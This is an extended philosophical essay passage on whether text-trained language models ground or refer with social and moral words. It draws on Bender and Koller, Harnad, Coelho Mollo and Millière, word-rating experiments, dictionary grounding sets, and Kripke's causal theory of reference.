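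A person who isn't sure about the bicycle can also ask whose it is. Jeong and colleagues' classifier returns a score for every picture and has no way to indicate that the answer depends on something outside the frame. A conversational VLM could generate a question about who owns the bicycle, but only if it had learned, most likely from text, that ownership matters.

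## Social concepts in models trained on text alone

If someone describes a woman riding off on her neighbour's bicycle, a large language model (LLM) trained only on text can reply that it matters whether he agreed, even though it has never seen a bicycle or met anyone who owned one. The image classifiers could not do this. LLMs use "consent", "apologise" and "betray" about as competently as most people who write those words.

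Nobody in the debate denies that these models can use a word like "betrayal" successfully. Two further claims are harder to establish. One is that a state inside the model refers to real betrayals, so that the state would be wrong if it became active when nobody had betrayed anyone. The other is that the model has felt understanding, meaning that there is something it is like for the model to grasp what a betrayal is. A model could use the word successfully without reference or felt understanding, and it could have reference without felt understanding.

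### An octopus on the line

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who talk through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is so good at spotting patterns that it learns to predict one islander's replies. Then it cuts the cable and replies in her place.

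The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult he has built for coconuts, it can congratulate him because it has seen similar replies to similar messages. But when a bear attacks him and he asks how to defend himself with some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

The argument behind the story starts from a definition. Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation

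M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, which are what speakers use the expressions to convey. Understanding "Help, a bear!" means getting from the expression to the intent, and intents usually concern something outside language. A collection of text contains only the expressions. Bender and Koller argue that a learner who sees one half of every pair cannot work out how the halves go together.

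Current LLMs give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks, having been trained on far more text than the two people's messages in Bender and Koller's thought experiment. Bender and Koller could reply that extra text makes mistakes rarer without supplying the missing communicative intents. That reply would save their argument, but then no conversation with a model could count as evidence against it.

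The argument is also weaker for some social words than for "bear", because people can promise, thank, apologise and refuse by telegraph. If one islander sends "I promise to light a fire at dawn", sending the message is making the promise. The octopus has therefore observed many real promises, as well as the complaints when someone failed to keep one. It could hardly make this promise sincerely, since it has never seen a fire and could not light one, but it has much better evidence about promises than about bears, which never pass through the cable.

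### Borrowed meaning

Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, reached a similar conclusion about LLMs in a dialogue with GPT-4. His argument draws on research showing that as few as about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary, either directly or through a chain of definitions. Many different sets of that size would work. A person who had grounded one set directly could learn the remaining words by reading, including "democracy", since Harnad holds that a definition is grounded if its content words are.

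An LLM trained only on text has no directly grounded words. Harnad argues that it therefore has no indirect grounding either, because a description only helps a learner who already knows what its words refer to. He calls the model's words "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who wrote its training text, just as a dictionary's words depend on the grounding of its lexicographers. The model can still help a reader ground a new word. Someone who has never met "schadenfreude" can learn it from a chatbot's explanation because they already know what pleasure and misfortune are.

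Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, allowed that an LLM inside an autonomous robot would have a chance of grounding its words, provided the robot could learn to recognise and handle the things its basic words refer to. He distinguishes grounding from felt understanding and thinks GPT-4 lacks both. He also thinks grounding would not explain why anything feels like something.

Being able to recognise and handle apples is a natural test of whether a system has grounded the word "apple". This kind of test is harder to apply to "promise", because recognising a promise mostly means following what people say to one another, and an LLM can pick promises out of a transcript. Harnad would presumably answer that, however well the model uses "promise", the words that define it, such as "person" and "do", still have to lead back to something the model can recognise.

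### How a vector might refer

An LLM represents each piece of text as a vector rather than as a symbol with an arbitrary shape. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether such vectors are ever about anything outside text, and distinguish five things that people call grounding. The table briefly defines each, with invented examples for the word "friend". In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) summarises the last four in similar terms.

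| Kind of grounding | What it links a representation to | Example for "friend" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The things in the world it is about | Actual friends |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations in the same mind | The remembered sound of a friend's laugh |
| Relational | Other linguistic representations | "Loyal", "enemy" |
| Communicative | Other speakers' use of the word | Two people settling whether a colleague counts as a friend |
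| Epistemic | A body of knowledge | An encyclopedia article on friendship |

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, and Cojocariu agrees, although he considers the problem unsolved. A link between "friend" and a remembered laugh connects two states of the same mind, so something else must explain why either is about a friend. For the same reason, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

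Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions instead, which they explain in a later post about the paper. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, though it may do so through many intermediate steps. Text makes this possible because people who perceive and act in the world wrote it. Collective predictive coding rests on a similar idea, that language encodes what many people have perceived. Second, evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because carrying that information was useful.

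After a chatbot has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by rewarding helpful, harmless and accurate answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this can satisfy the second condition. Suppose a state in a model tends to be active when someone in a passage breaks a promise. Trainers ask whether Anna broke her promise and reward correct answers. Changes that make the state more reliable earn more reward, so training keeps them. The state then has the function of indicating broken promises. If it becomes active when Anna's friend had released her from the promise, it has misrepresented the situation.

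Predicting text may be enough to ground concepts in domains with strict rules. Researchers have trained models to predict legal moves in a board game and found internal states that encode the position of the pieces and affect the predictions. Social life is much less orderly, but predicting what a character in a novel will say next may also require keeping track of what she knows.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument seems stronger for "uranium" than for "harm". The accuracy of an answer about uranium depends on uranium, but a reward for harmlessness often depends on a rater's opinion of a text. Training could therefore favour a state that indicates what raters disapprove of rather than harm itself. The difference would matter whenever raters objected to something harmless or overlooked a harm. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves raise the possibility that a model's contents don't match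 human concepts.

Another worry is that reference of this kind is too easy to achieve. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's post pointed out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, since they claim only that some states refer, and say explicitly that this does not imply a mind or any understanding of language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful reference then achieves. At a minimum, a model could be wrong about harm by the standard its own states set, as well as by its readers' standard, but this wouldn't show that the model understands what harm is.

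Harnad rejects the proposal because he thinks reference requires an ability to recognise and handle the referent, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière think it requires a certain history. Building better chatbots won't settle the disagreement, since the two sides could agree on everything a chatbot can do.

### Circumventing the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that LLMs avoid the symbol grounding problem without solving it. Floridi and another philosopher proposed the zero semantic commitment condition, which LLMs thoroughly breach because they learn from billions of sentences that already mean something to people.

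Floridi and colleagues compare two ways of answering a question. Let h stand for a person's situation, including what she knows and wants to find out. She can consult things people have written and interpret them, which gives a set of supported propositions, P_human(h). Or she can ask an LLM and interpret its output, which gives P_AI(h). The LLM's answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

and a hallucination is any proposition in the first set that isn't in the second. Suppose she asks what can release someone from a promise, and reliable sources support two answers, the consent of the person who received it and a serious emergency. An LLM that mentions only consent is incomplete but sound. If it adds that promises expire after a year, it is hallucinating.

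An LLM's answer can be sound in this sense but false, for example if it repeats a mistake that all the sources made about whether some animal feels pain. The framework also shows why vague questions are risky. People in many different situations might ask whether it was wrong to take the bicycle. To be sure of a sound answer, the LLM should state only what holds in all of those situations, such as that it depends on whose bicycle it was and what the owner had agreed to.

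People also have a third route, direct experience of the world, which LLMs lack. Floridi and colleagues therefore conclude that LLMs rely on content that people have already grounded. This describes well how an LLM can explain consent without ever having asked for it. However, the diagram proves little against Coelho Mollo and Millière, because it assigns the interpretation of the LLM's output to the user from the start. It would also fit a model whose internal states did refer to promises.

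### Do thinkers need senses?

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues, contrary to what many critics of LLMs assume, that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think without ever having had senses. Such a being might do mathematics or reflect on its own existence. If pure thinkers are possible, an LLM's lack of senses does not by itself show that it cannot think or understand. The argument leaves open whether any LLM thinks or understands.

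Mathematics is the easiest case for a thinker with no input from the world. Such a thinker might form an idea of another mind by analogy with its own, but it is hard to see how it would acquire the concepts "handshake" or "neighbour" without input from a world that contained them. An LLM gets such input from text, so for social concepts, what text can supply matters more than whether thought is possible without input.

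Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take a position between Chalmers and Harnad. They think an agent without a physical body could get its grounding by acting in a digital environment and observing the results. They argue that predicting language doesn't require even this kind of grounding, and they treat LLMs that pass the Turing test as proof. But the proof works only if those LLMs are ungrounded, which Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute.

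### Ratings of 4,442 words

Part of the dispute can be tested by experiment. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* describes research that looks for measurable differences between the concepts of models trained only on text and those of systems that also learn from other sources. The paper argues that if there are no such differences, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question at hand.

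In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people using two large collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people rated words on scales such as valence (how good or bad the thing is), arousal (how exciting or calming) and dominance (how much control the word makes one feel). In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. The two collections share 4,442 words.

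The researchers gave almost the same instructions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images. They changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience" because a model kept replying that it had no body. Each model rated the words four times.

The models' ratings matched people's average ratings most closely for valence, with correlations from 0.78 for PaLM to 0.93 for GPT-4. For arousal, the correlation was about 0.65 in the three models with reported figures. Xu and colleagues also compared the models with individuals. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each model's agreement with individual people fell short of people's agreement with one another. A negative number means that the model agreed with people more than they agreed with one another, which can happen because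 individual ratings are noisy.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.61 | −0.17 | −0.79 | −0.49 |
| Arousal | −0.48 | −0.36 | −0.46 | −0.49 |
| Dominance | −0.53 | 0.08 | −0.59 | −0.18 |
| Sensations inside the body | 1.84 | 3.46 | 0.11 | 4.06 |
| Sight | 1.44 | 2.10 | −0.47 | 1.79 |
| Actions with the hand or arm | 1.16 | 2.19 | −0.40 | 1.85 |

For emotion words, the most relevant result is that three of the four models were much worse at judging how far people experience things through sensations inside the body than at judging whether those things are good or bad (their valence). Writers who mention grief nearly always make it clear that grief is bad, but they seldom describe how it feels in the stomach. GPT-4 agreed with people about valence more than they agreed with one another, and about bodily sensations almost as much as they did.

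Training on images seems to have helped with visual scales. Xu and colleagues found that how closely a scale was related to vision in the human ratings explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. However, the newer models probably differed from the older ones in many other ways, and the companies have not released the details of their training. DeepSeek-V3, a model trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so much of the improvement may not have needed images. Images made little difference to emotion. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation for valence rose from 0.90 to 0.93, and the correlation for arousal stayed at 0.64.

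The study has no scale for how social a word is. The models may also have been trained on some of the human ratings, which were already public. When the researchers repeated the arousal test with another set of human ratings, Gemini's correlation dropped from 0.66 to 0.15.

Training can also bring a model's ratings closer to human ones. *Large Language Models Without Grounding* (2026) describes a method in which a model estimates a rating, receives the human rating and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that fine-tuning on some of the human sensory and motor ratings substantially improves a model's performance. A model could learn in this way that people experience "kick" with their legs without having a body itself. Agreement on ratings is therefore evidence of successful use, which a model can acquire from more human judgements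 without any new contact with the things people judged.

### What comes to mind

A rating scale shows the model what to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) removed this cue by asking 21 LLMs to list whatever came to mind for abstract words. In the first of two experiments, each model listed four properties or situations for each of 293 nouns, ten times. Another LLM sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, internal states and emotion, social content, and verbal association. Sorting some of the answers by hand barely changed the results.

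Models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer internal states and emotions. They mentioned social content about as often as people did, but not necessarily for the same words. The best model's correlation with people, averaged over the four categories, was 0.37, whereas Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that two groups of people would correlate at 0.97. In the second experiment, which used 236 other abstract words, the best model reached 0.33 and people reached 0.91. Larger models did no better.

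The same models did well when the researchers returned to rating scales. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including emotion, morality and how social each word is. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. An LLM can therefore rate "justice" as strongly related to emotion when asked, but it rarely mentions emotion otherwise.

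The gap between 0.37 and 0.97 probably exaggerates the difference. The human figure comes from comparing averages over many people, while ten lists from one model are more like one person answering ten times. The people in the first experiment also responded to German words, while the models responded to English translations. But some of the difference is probably real, because the second experiment found a similar gap and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

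Chlapanis and colleagues attribute the models' weakness at associating words like "justice" with feelings to training on text prediction. However, the leading models they tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, can also process images. If learning from images were enough to create this association, these models should have done better. As with image-trained moral judgement, images add information about how things look, which does not supply the missing connection to feelings.

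### What blind people know about appearances

People born blind are the closest human comparison to models trained on text alone, because they learn about colour and other purely visual properties from what others say. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people. Participants ordered animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked the odd one out by shape.

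The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have known colours best if they simply remembered descriptions such as "elephants are grey". The blind participants' mistakes suggested that they inferred an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat. For example, someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can infer that it has fur without being told.

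A later study by Kim, Bedny and others, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), found a similar pattern. Blind participants were less likely than sighted participants to say that bananas are yellow, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought two bananas were more likely to share a colour than two cars were, and gave similar explanations. The blind participants had evidently learned more from conversation about how colour works than about the colours of particular things.

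This is encouraging for LLMs, since social concepts depend heavily on such explanations. Knowing why a promise binds people is more like knowing why two bananas are the same colour than knowing that bananas are yellow. An LLM is also trained on far more language than any blind person hears. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, which surely mentions the colour of bananas.

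But Harnad's reply to the comparison is convincing. Blind people ground what others tell them in their own experience, which includes touch, hearing and movement. They have also kept promises, hurt people's feelings and waited for someone who didn't turn up, so they are hardly deprived of the experience behind social concepts. The studies show that language can make up for a missing sense in people who have the others, not that it can make up for all of them.

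### Looking inside the models

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model has linked a word to anything, so some researchers examine its internal states. Chlapanis and colleagues examined two of Google's smaller Gemma 3 models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They wrote sentences that ended just before a particular noun, recorded which features were active when the model was about to supply it, and checked whether these features tracked human ratings.

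For most scales, the best feature's correlation with human ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8. When the researchers strengthened the best feature for the social scale, one of the models produced 14.7% more social properties, so the feature influences what that model writes. Some features also responded to words outside their category. These results show that a model sorts words roughly as people do. This is relational grounding, because it connects the word "friend" to other social words rather than to actual friends.

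*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) looks for links between words and scenes in language models. The researchers trained models on conversations between parents and children that included descriptions of the surroundings. They used one token for an object in the description and an unrelated token for its spoken name, so the models could not match the two by form. The models still learned to expect the name when the object was present. They did this mostly in the middle layers, where parts of the network collected information from the scene and used it to predict the next word. The researchers found a similar mechanism when they used images.

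This is evidence that links from words to scenes can form without anyone programming them. But in the text version the scene was a string of tokens, so Harnad could say that the model had only connected one symbol to another. Promises would also be harder to study this way than objects, because someone would have to do the difficult part, recognising the promise, before writing "a promise" into the description of the scene.

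### What text carries

An LLM could learn from novels, advice columns and court reports what humiliates people, why an audience makes it worse and how humiliation differs from embarrassment. It could also learn that humiliation is bad, and valence is the feature models recover best. These sources also contain arguments about whether a particular joke was humiliating, so a model can learn where people disagree, which it could not learn from a single label on a photograph. People also often humiliate each other in writing, so the training text includes real instances as well as descriptions.

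Text is much less informative about how to recognise humiliation that nobody mentions. A colleague who laughs along with a joke about her accent may show her discomfort only by laughing slightly late, and people who notice such things rarely write them down. Text also contains little about how humiliation feels in the body, as the ratings of internal sensation and the emotions missing from the word lists suggest. A model may learn from common phrases that humiliated people feel hot and want to disappear, but it will miss whatever writers found too obvious or too hard to express.

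A model trained on text alone can learn that humiliation matters enormously to people without caring about it itself. None of the evidence about ratings, features or reference addresses whether humiliation matters to the model.

Text also over-represents the people who write. A model can learn about humiliation from many first-hand accounts, but everything it reads about the distress of babies and animals was written by observers.

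## Beings known only by description

Moral concepts apply to many people and animals that the agent using them will never meet. A law on pollution affects people who haven't been born, and a famine appeal concerns strangers. An agent has to ground its concepts of such beings indirectly, through descriptions, and nobody can correct a mistaken concept by showing it an example.

### From zebras to hidden unicorns

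Some descriptions are easy to check. A girl who knows zebras only as striped horses can point to an animal at the zoo and call it a zebra, and a keeper can tell her it's an okapi. She can also improve the description by noticing the zebra's stiff, upright mane.

A learner can't see a living dodo, but bones, paintings and sailors' reports survive, and a skeleton could show that the painters made the bird too fat. For unicorns, she has only stories and pictures. If she thinks unicorns have two horns, she can learn from a tapestry what other people mean by the word, but she can't be right or wrong about the animal itself because it doesn't exist.

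The first child born in Lisbon in 2100 is also known only by description. Somebody will eventually be able to check what people now believe about this child, but most of those deciding on the city's sea defences today won't live to learn the result. Their decisions may also affect which child it is.

In *On the Virtues of Theft Over Honest Toil* (1996), Harnad described a "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with one horn that vanishes without trace whenever anyone turns their senses or a measuring instrument on it. He was answering the objection that perception can't ground a word like "good", because good things have no sensory feature in common. No one could ever perceive a peekaboo unicorn, but Harnad thought the phrase was as meaningful as "zebra" to anyone who had grounded "horse", "horn", "sense", "measuring instrument" and "vanish". In his view, the phrase has meaning whether or not the animal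 exists.

Harnad's peekaboo unicorn does not fit easily with his own definition of grounding. He counts a symbol as grounded if a robot can pick out the kind of sensory input it refers to, but peekaboo unicorns produce no input. He replies that the description would prepare a learner to recognise the first one she met, although she never will meet one. But if a one-horned horse stayed in view, it would not be a peekaboo unicorn, so the description can only rule animals out. The example shows that people can understand a phrase and reason with it without being able to apply it. It is less useful for understanding "good", because nobody has described goodness as clearly as Harnad described his unicorn.

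### Teaching a network with words alone

A description is useful only if it changes what the learner does when it encounters the thing described. Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, showed how this can happen in a small neural network.

The network had an artificial retina of 49 units, six units for words, and five hidden units that received input from both. It first learned to sort pictures of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, and then to name them, with correction after each attempt. In the last stage, the researchers gave it pairs of words instead of pictures, such as "circle" with "symmetric" and "ellipse" with "asymmetric", and trained it to repeat both. Squares counted as symmetric and rectangles as asymmetric.

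They then showed it pictures without any words. No picture had come with the word "symmetric" or "asymmetric" before, but across ten such networks 92% of the answers were correct. Presumably a picture of a circle put the hidden units into much the same state as the word "circle" did, and the network had learned to follow that state with "symmetric". Networks that had skipped the naming stage, and so had not grounded the words in the description, answered correctly only 63% of the time.

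The test was fairly easy, as Cangelosi and colleagues acknowledge. Before the networks learned any names, they represented circles as more like squares than like ellipses. "Symmetric" was also a new word for shapes they had seen many times, whereas the girl at the zoo has to recognise an animal she has never seen.

### Thieves and toilers

Harnad calls learning from descriptions "symbolic theft", because the learner gets a category without working for it, though whoever shares it loses nothing. He calls learning by trial and error "toil". Cangelosi and Harnad compare the two in a simulation in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil*.

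Their foragers moved around a grid of 400 cells containing 40 mushrooms. Mushrooms with black spots were good to eat. Those with a dark stalk gave off a toxin. A forager could block the toxin by digging into the ground, which also marked the place. Many more mushrooms would soon grow where one had both features, so the best policy was to eat it, mark the place and return later. Three other features were irrelevant.

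Each forager was a neural network with five hidden units and eight output units. The inputs were the direction of the nearest mushroom, its five features and three possible calls from other foragers. The outputs controlled the forager's movements, actions and calls. In each generation the best 20 of the 100 foragers had five offspring each, which did not inherit what their parents had learned.

For 200 generations, the foragers learned by toil only to eat, to mark, and to make the calls EAT and MARK. In later generations, each forager also had a second stage of life, in which it learned when to return. Toilers learned this from the mushrooms' features, while thieves received no information about them and had to rely on calls. Over ten runs, the best thieves correctly returned to an average of 54.7 mushrooms and the best toilers to 44.1. When Cangelosi and Harnad began with 50 of each, thieves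 took over the whole population in fewer than ten generations.

Cangelosi and Harnad suggest that this advantage led humans to evolve language, though they admit that a toy world may not scale up. But the thieves had some help. Every mushroom of a given kind came with the same call, while its irrelevant features varied, so calls were a cleaner signal than features. No caller lied or made a mistake. The program also corrected the thieves' decisions about returning, just as it corrected the toilers', so the thieves weren't relying on hearsay alone. And all the foragers had come across mushrooms with both features during the first stage. The simulation supports the modest claim that accurate reports save effort, but it doesn't test what a learner can get from reports about something it will never encounter, when it can't discover that the reports are false.

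### How many words have to come first?

Anyone who learns words from definitions must already know some words that they learned another way. Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008) write in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* that something has to break the circularity of definitions. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) asked how many words a person would need to know to learn all the others from a dictionary. Harnad contributed to this research and drew his estimate of about 1,000 words from it.

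The researchers treated a dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. Let U be the set of words that a learner already knows. Another word is definable from U if every word in its definition is either in U or definable from U. U is a grounding set if

U ∪ Def(U) = V

where Def(U) contains all the words definable from U and V is the whole dictionary. A minimal grounding set is a grounding set of the smallest possible size.

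Here is an invented five-word dictionary. As in the study, only content words count, so the last column leaves out words like "not" and "someone".

| Word | Definition | Content words in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Such as one would want | Want |
| Want | To be after something good | Good |
| Bad | Not good | Good |
| Harm | That which is bad for someone | Bad |
| Cruel | Wanting harm for someone | Want, harm |

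A learner who knows only "good" can look up "want" and "bad", then "harm", and finally "cruel". Knowing only "want" is also enough, because the learner can look up "good" and then the rest, so either word is a minimal grounding set. But someone who knows only "bad", "harm" and "cruel" can't learn "good" or "want", because those two words define each other. A grounding set has to include at least one word from every such circle.

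To simplify the search, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues first removed words that were not used in any definition, then repeated this step until every remaining word was used in the definition of another remaining word. In the example, this removes "cruel", "harm" and "bad" in turn. They call the remaining words the kernel. The search was still so computationally hard that they found only nearly minimal sets for the two larger dictionaries.

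| Dictionary | Words | Words in the kernel | Words in the smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

At most about 1.5% of the words are therefore enough to define the rest. The figures depend on drastic simplifications, which the researchers list. They used only the first meaning of each word and ignored grammar and word order. In the five-word dictionary, this reduces the definitions of both "want" and "bad" to "good". A real learner would also need to understand "not", and would probably need more words than the table shows.

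Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues don't claim that anyone learns a language this way. They expect people to combine definitions with direct experience throughout their lives.

### Where social words come in

People can learn many social and mental words from definitions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues give the example of "Schadenfreude", which means glee at another's misfortune. They think people probably learn "another" and "misfortune" from definitions too, but that they have to learn "glee" from experience. A teacher points to someone who looks gleeful and has reason to be, and then to someone who doesn't. The learner has to infer the feeling from behaviour, and the researchers think people do this well enough to agree on the word.

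In *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, Harnad defines democracy as "leader chosen by vote" and says that this works just as "zebra" does. But "leader" and "vote" are themselves social words. A raised hand is a vote only if the people in the room accept a rule that counts it as one, so the definition leads to the same difficulty as "promise". "Vote" may be definable in turn, but each definition is likely to refer to what people want, intend or accept.

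In the five-word dictionary, the only circle consists of an evaluative word, "good", and a mental one, "want". No matter how many horses and mushrooms a learner had handled, it would need some other way to learn one of these two words. If real dictionaries contain circles made up entirely of evaluative and mental words, every grounding set must include at least one such word. Defining "want" as "reach for" would break the circle, but the definition would be inaccurate, because people also reach for medicine they would rather not take. A grounding set probably has to include a few mental or evaluative words, but many others, including "cruel", can probably be left out.

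The dictionary studies don't settle this. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues compared words by frequency, concreteness and the age at which people learn them, but not by whether they were social, and left the study of individual words for later. They did find that most of the kernel belongs to a large, tightly connected core, whose words were less concrete on average than the rest of the kernel. Core words made up between 51% and 84% of the smallest grounding sets, so the words that have to come first may include some that don't name things one can point to.

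### Whom is the description about?

A learner can understand every word of a description without knowing whom it is about. Around 1910, the philosopher Bertrand Russell distinguished things a person knows by acquaintance, because they are directly present to her mind, from things she knows only by description, as "the so-and-so". He thought that any description she understands must lead back to things she is acquainted with, a requirement that resembles Harnad's for definitions. He also held that an ordinary name is usually short for a description.

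On Russell's analysis, "the F is G" means that exactly one thing is F and that this thing is G:

∃x [F(x) ∧ ∀y (F(y) → y = x) ∧ G(x)]

The sentence "The first child born in Lisbon in 2100 will be left-handed" is about whichever child fits the description, although nobody can say yet who that is. If no children are born in Lisbon that year, nobody fits the description and the sentence is false.

In *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that what a name refers to usually depends on the name's history rather than on a description. Someone first names a thing, in what Kripke called a baptism, and later speakers pick up the name from earlier ones. The name still refers to the original thing, even if the people now using it believe nothing true about that thing.

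In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) give the example of Luke, a student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with proving arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel did. Luke texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. If "Peano" were short for "the man who proved arithmetic incomplete", Luke would have said something true about Gödel. It seems clear that he has instead said something false about Peano.

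A defender of Russell could reply that Luke's description is really "the man people call Peano". Kripke answered this kind of reply by saying that the man's contemporaries might have called him something else. Luke could still mean "the man my community refers to as Peano", but then the community's history with the name determines whom he is talking about, which is most of what Kripke argued for.

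People also defer to experts. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, yet someone who points to an elm and says "that's a beech" is wrong, because "beech" refers to the trees that botanists call beeches. This example, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is less helpful for moral concepts. A court can decide who counts as a victim in law, but people can still argue that it decided wrongly, and no further group of experts can settle the argument.

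The two theories handle different beings well. The chain for "dodo" leads back to sailors who saw the bird, so a girl who thinks dodos were mammals is mistaken about dodos. The chain for "unicorn" leads back to storytellers. No chain can begin with the child in Lisbon, because nobody has met her. On Kripke's account, people can introduce a name through a description, so they could start calling her Ana today. But until she is born, only the description connects "Ana" to anyone, and if it fits nobody, the name refers to no one.

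### The history of a language model's words

Mandelkern and Linzen use Kripke's theory of names to answer the argument that a language model's words can't refer because the model has only received strings of text. If ants crawling in the sand happened to trace a sentence containing "Peano", the name wouldn't refer to the mathematician, because nothing would connect the ants' trail to him. But the people who wrote "Peano" in a model's training text were using a name with a history that goes back to him. If the model belongs to the community that shares this history, its "Peano" refers to him too, even if everything it generates about him is false.

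This requires less than Coelho Mollo and Millière do, since they also require training to have given the model's internal states the function of carrying information. It conflicts more directly with Harnad. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid people call "water" looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth had the same beliefs about "water" but referred to different liquids. Harnad prefers a "narrow" account, in which a category depends only on what reaches the senses. On his account, the two groups would have the same category until some instrument could tell the liquids apart.

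One objection is that a language model doesn't belong to any community of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to prove that it does, but they think its ordinary-looking conversation is some evidence for it. They consider two conditions that a model might fail to meet. Speakers may need to draw some of the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but models are good at connecting words with other words. Speakers may also need to intend to use a word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen think it would be unfair to demand more of a model than of small children, who seem to have this intention without thinking about reference or communities. But they accept that even a minimal intention might require consciousness or goals of one's own, and the philosopher Gary Ostertag argues that models lack the intention.

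In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) offer a way around this. A printed copy of a book about Shakespeare refers to him, even though the printing press intends nothing, because a causal chain connects the copy to an original that somebody wrote. They argue that a model's words can get their reference from the training text in a similar way. This fits Harnad's complaint that such words are parasitic on the people who wrote them. Their account works less well when a model makes up a name for something new, because the name has no original use to inherit from.

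Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, a man who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. He learns to use the screen well enough to write "Get me out of here!", and most people would agree that he can also write about Peano. The example shows that someone can refer to Peano without having had contact with him. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and people may credit him with reference partly because they assume he has a mind like theirs. Sceptics about language models reject that assumption in the models' case.

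Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself does, and I find the case for the words stronger. If a chatbot falsely states that a named councillor took bribes, the councillor has good reason to object that the statement is about her, whether or not the chatbot meant anyone.

### Wrong, empty or impossible to check

A causal chain can let an agent refer to something even if all its descriptions of that thing are false. Suppose an agent has only been told, falsely, that the people in the next valley are thieves. It can still refer to them, and may treat them badly because of what it was told. The five-word dictionary's definition of "cruel" is wrong in a similar way. Someone who leaves a dog in a hot car because the kennel costs too much doesn't want the dog to be harmed, so an agent that relied on the definition would not call this cruel. Better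 descriptions, or a visit to the valley, would correct such mistakes.

A description can also be clear and fit nobody. Suppose a fraudulent charity sends letters about Maria, a hungry six-year-old who doesn't exist. An agent that reads one may have grounded every word in it and be able to recognise a hungry child, but still wrongly believe that Maria exists. Improving its concept of hunger wouldn't correct that mistake, though an investigator could discover that there is no such child. Parents who save for a grandchild may likewise never have one, even though nothing was wrong with their idea of a grandchild.

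In other cases, a description may be accurate and its subject real, but nobody can find out. A shepherd who died in 1300 and left no trace may have had a limp. Harnad's example is a toadstool that looks and tastes like an edible mushroom but causes birth defects in the eater's great-grandchildren. A forager that learns only from the consequences of its meals will never discover the difference, though in principle an instrument might reveal it, or someone who knew could tell the forager. Nobody could detect a peekaboo unicorn even in principle, because it vanishes whenever anyone checks for it by any method.

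A training signal is only as accurate as the trainers' own information. Trainers can correct an agent's beliefs about zebras and, with some effort, about Maria. But if they reward it for stating that the shepherd had a limp, they are teaching it their guess, because they can't find out whether the statement is true.

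## Concepts of what another being feels

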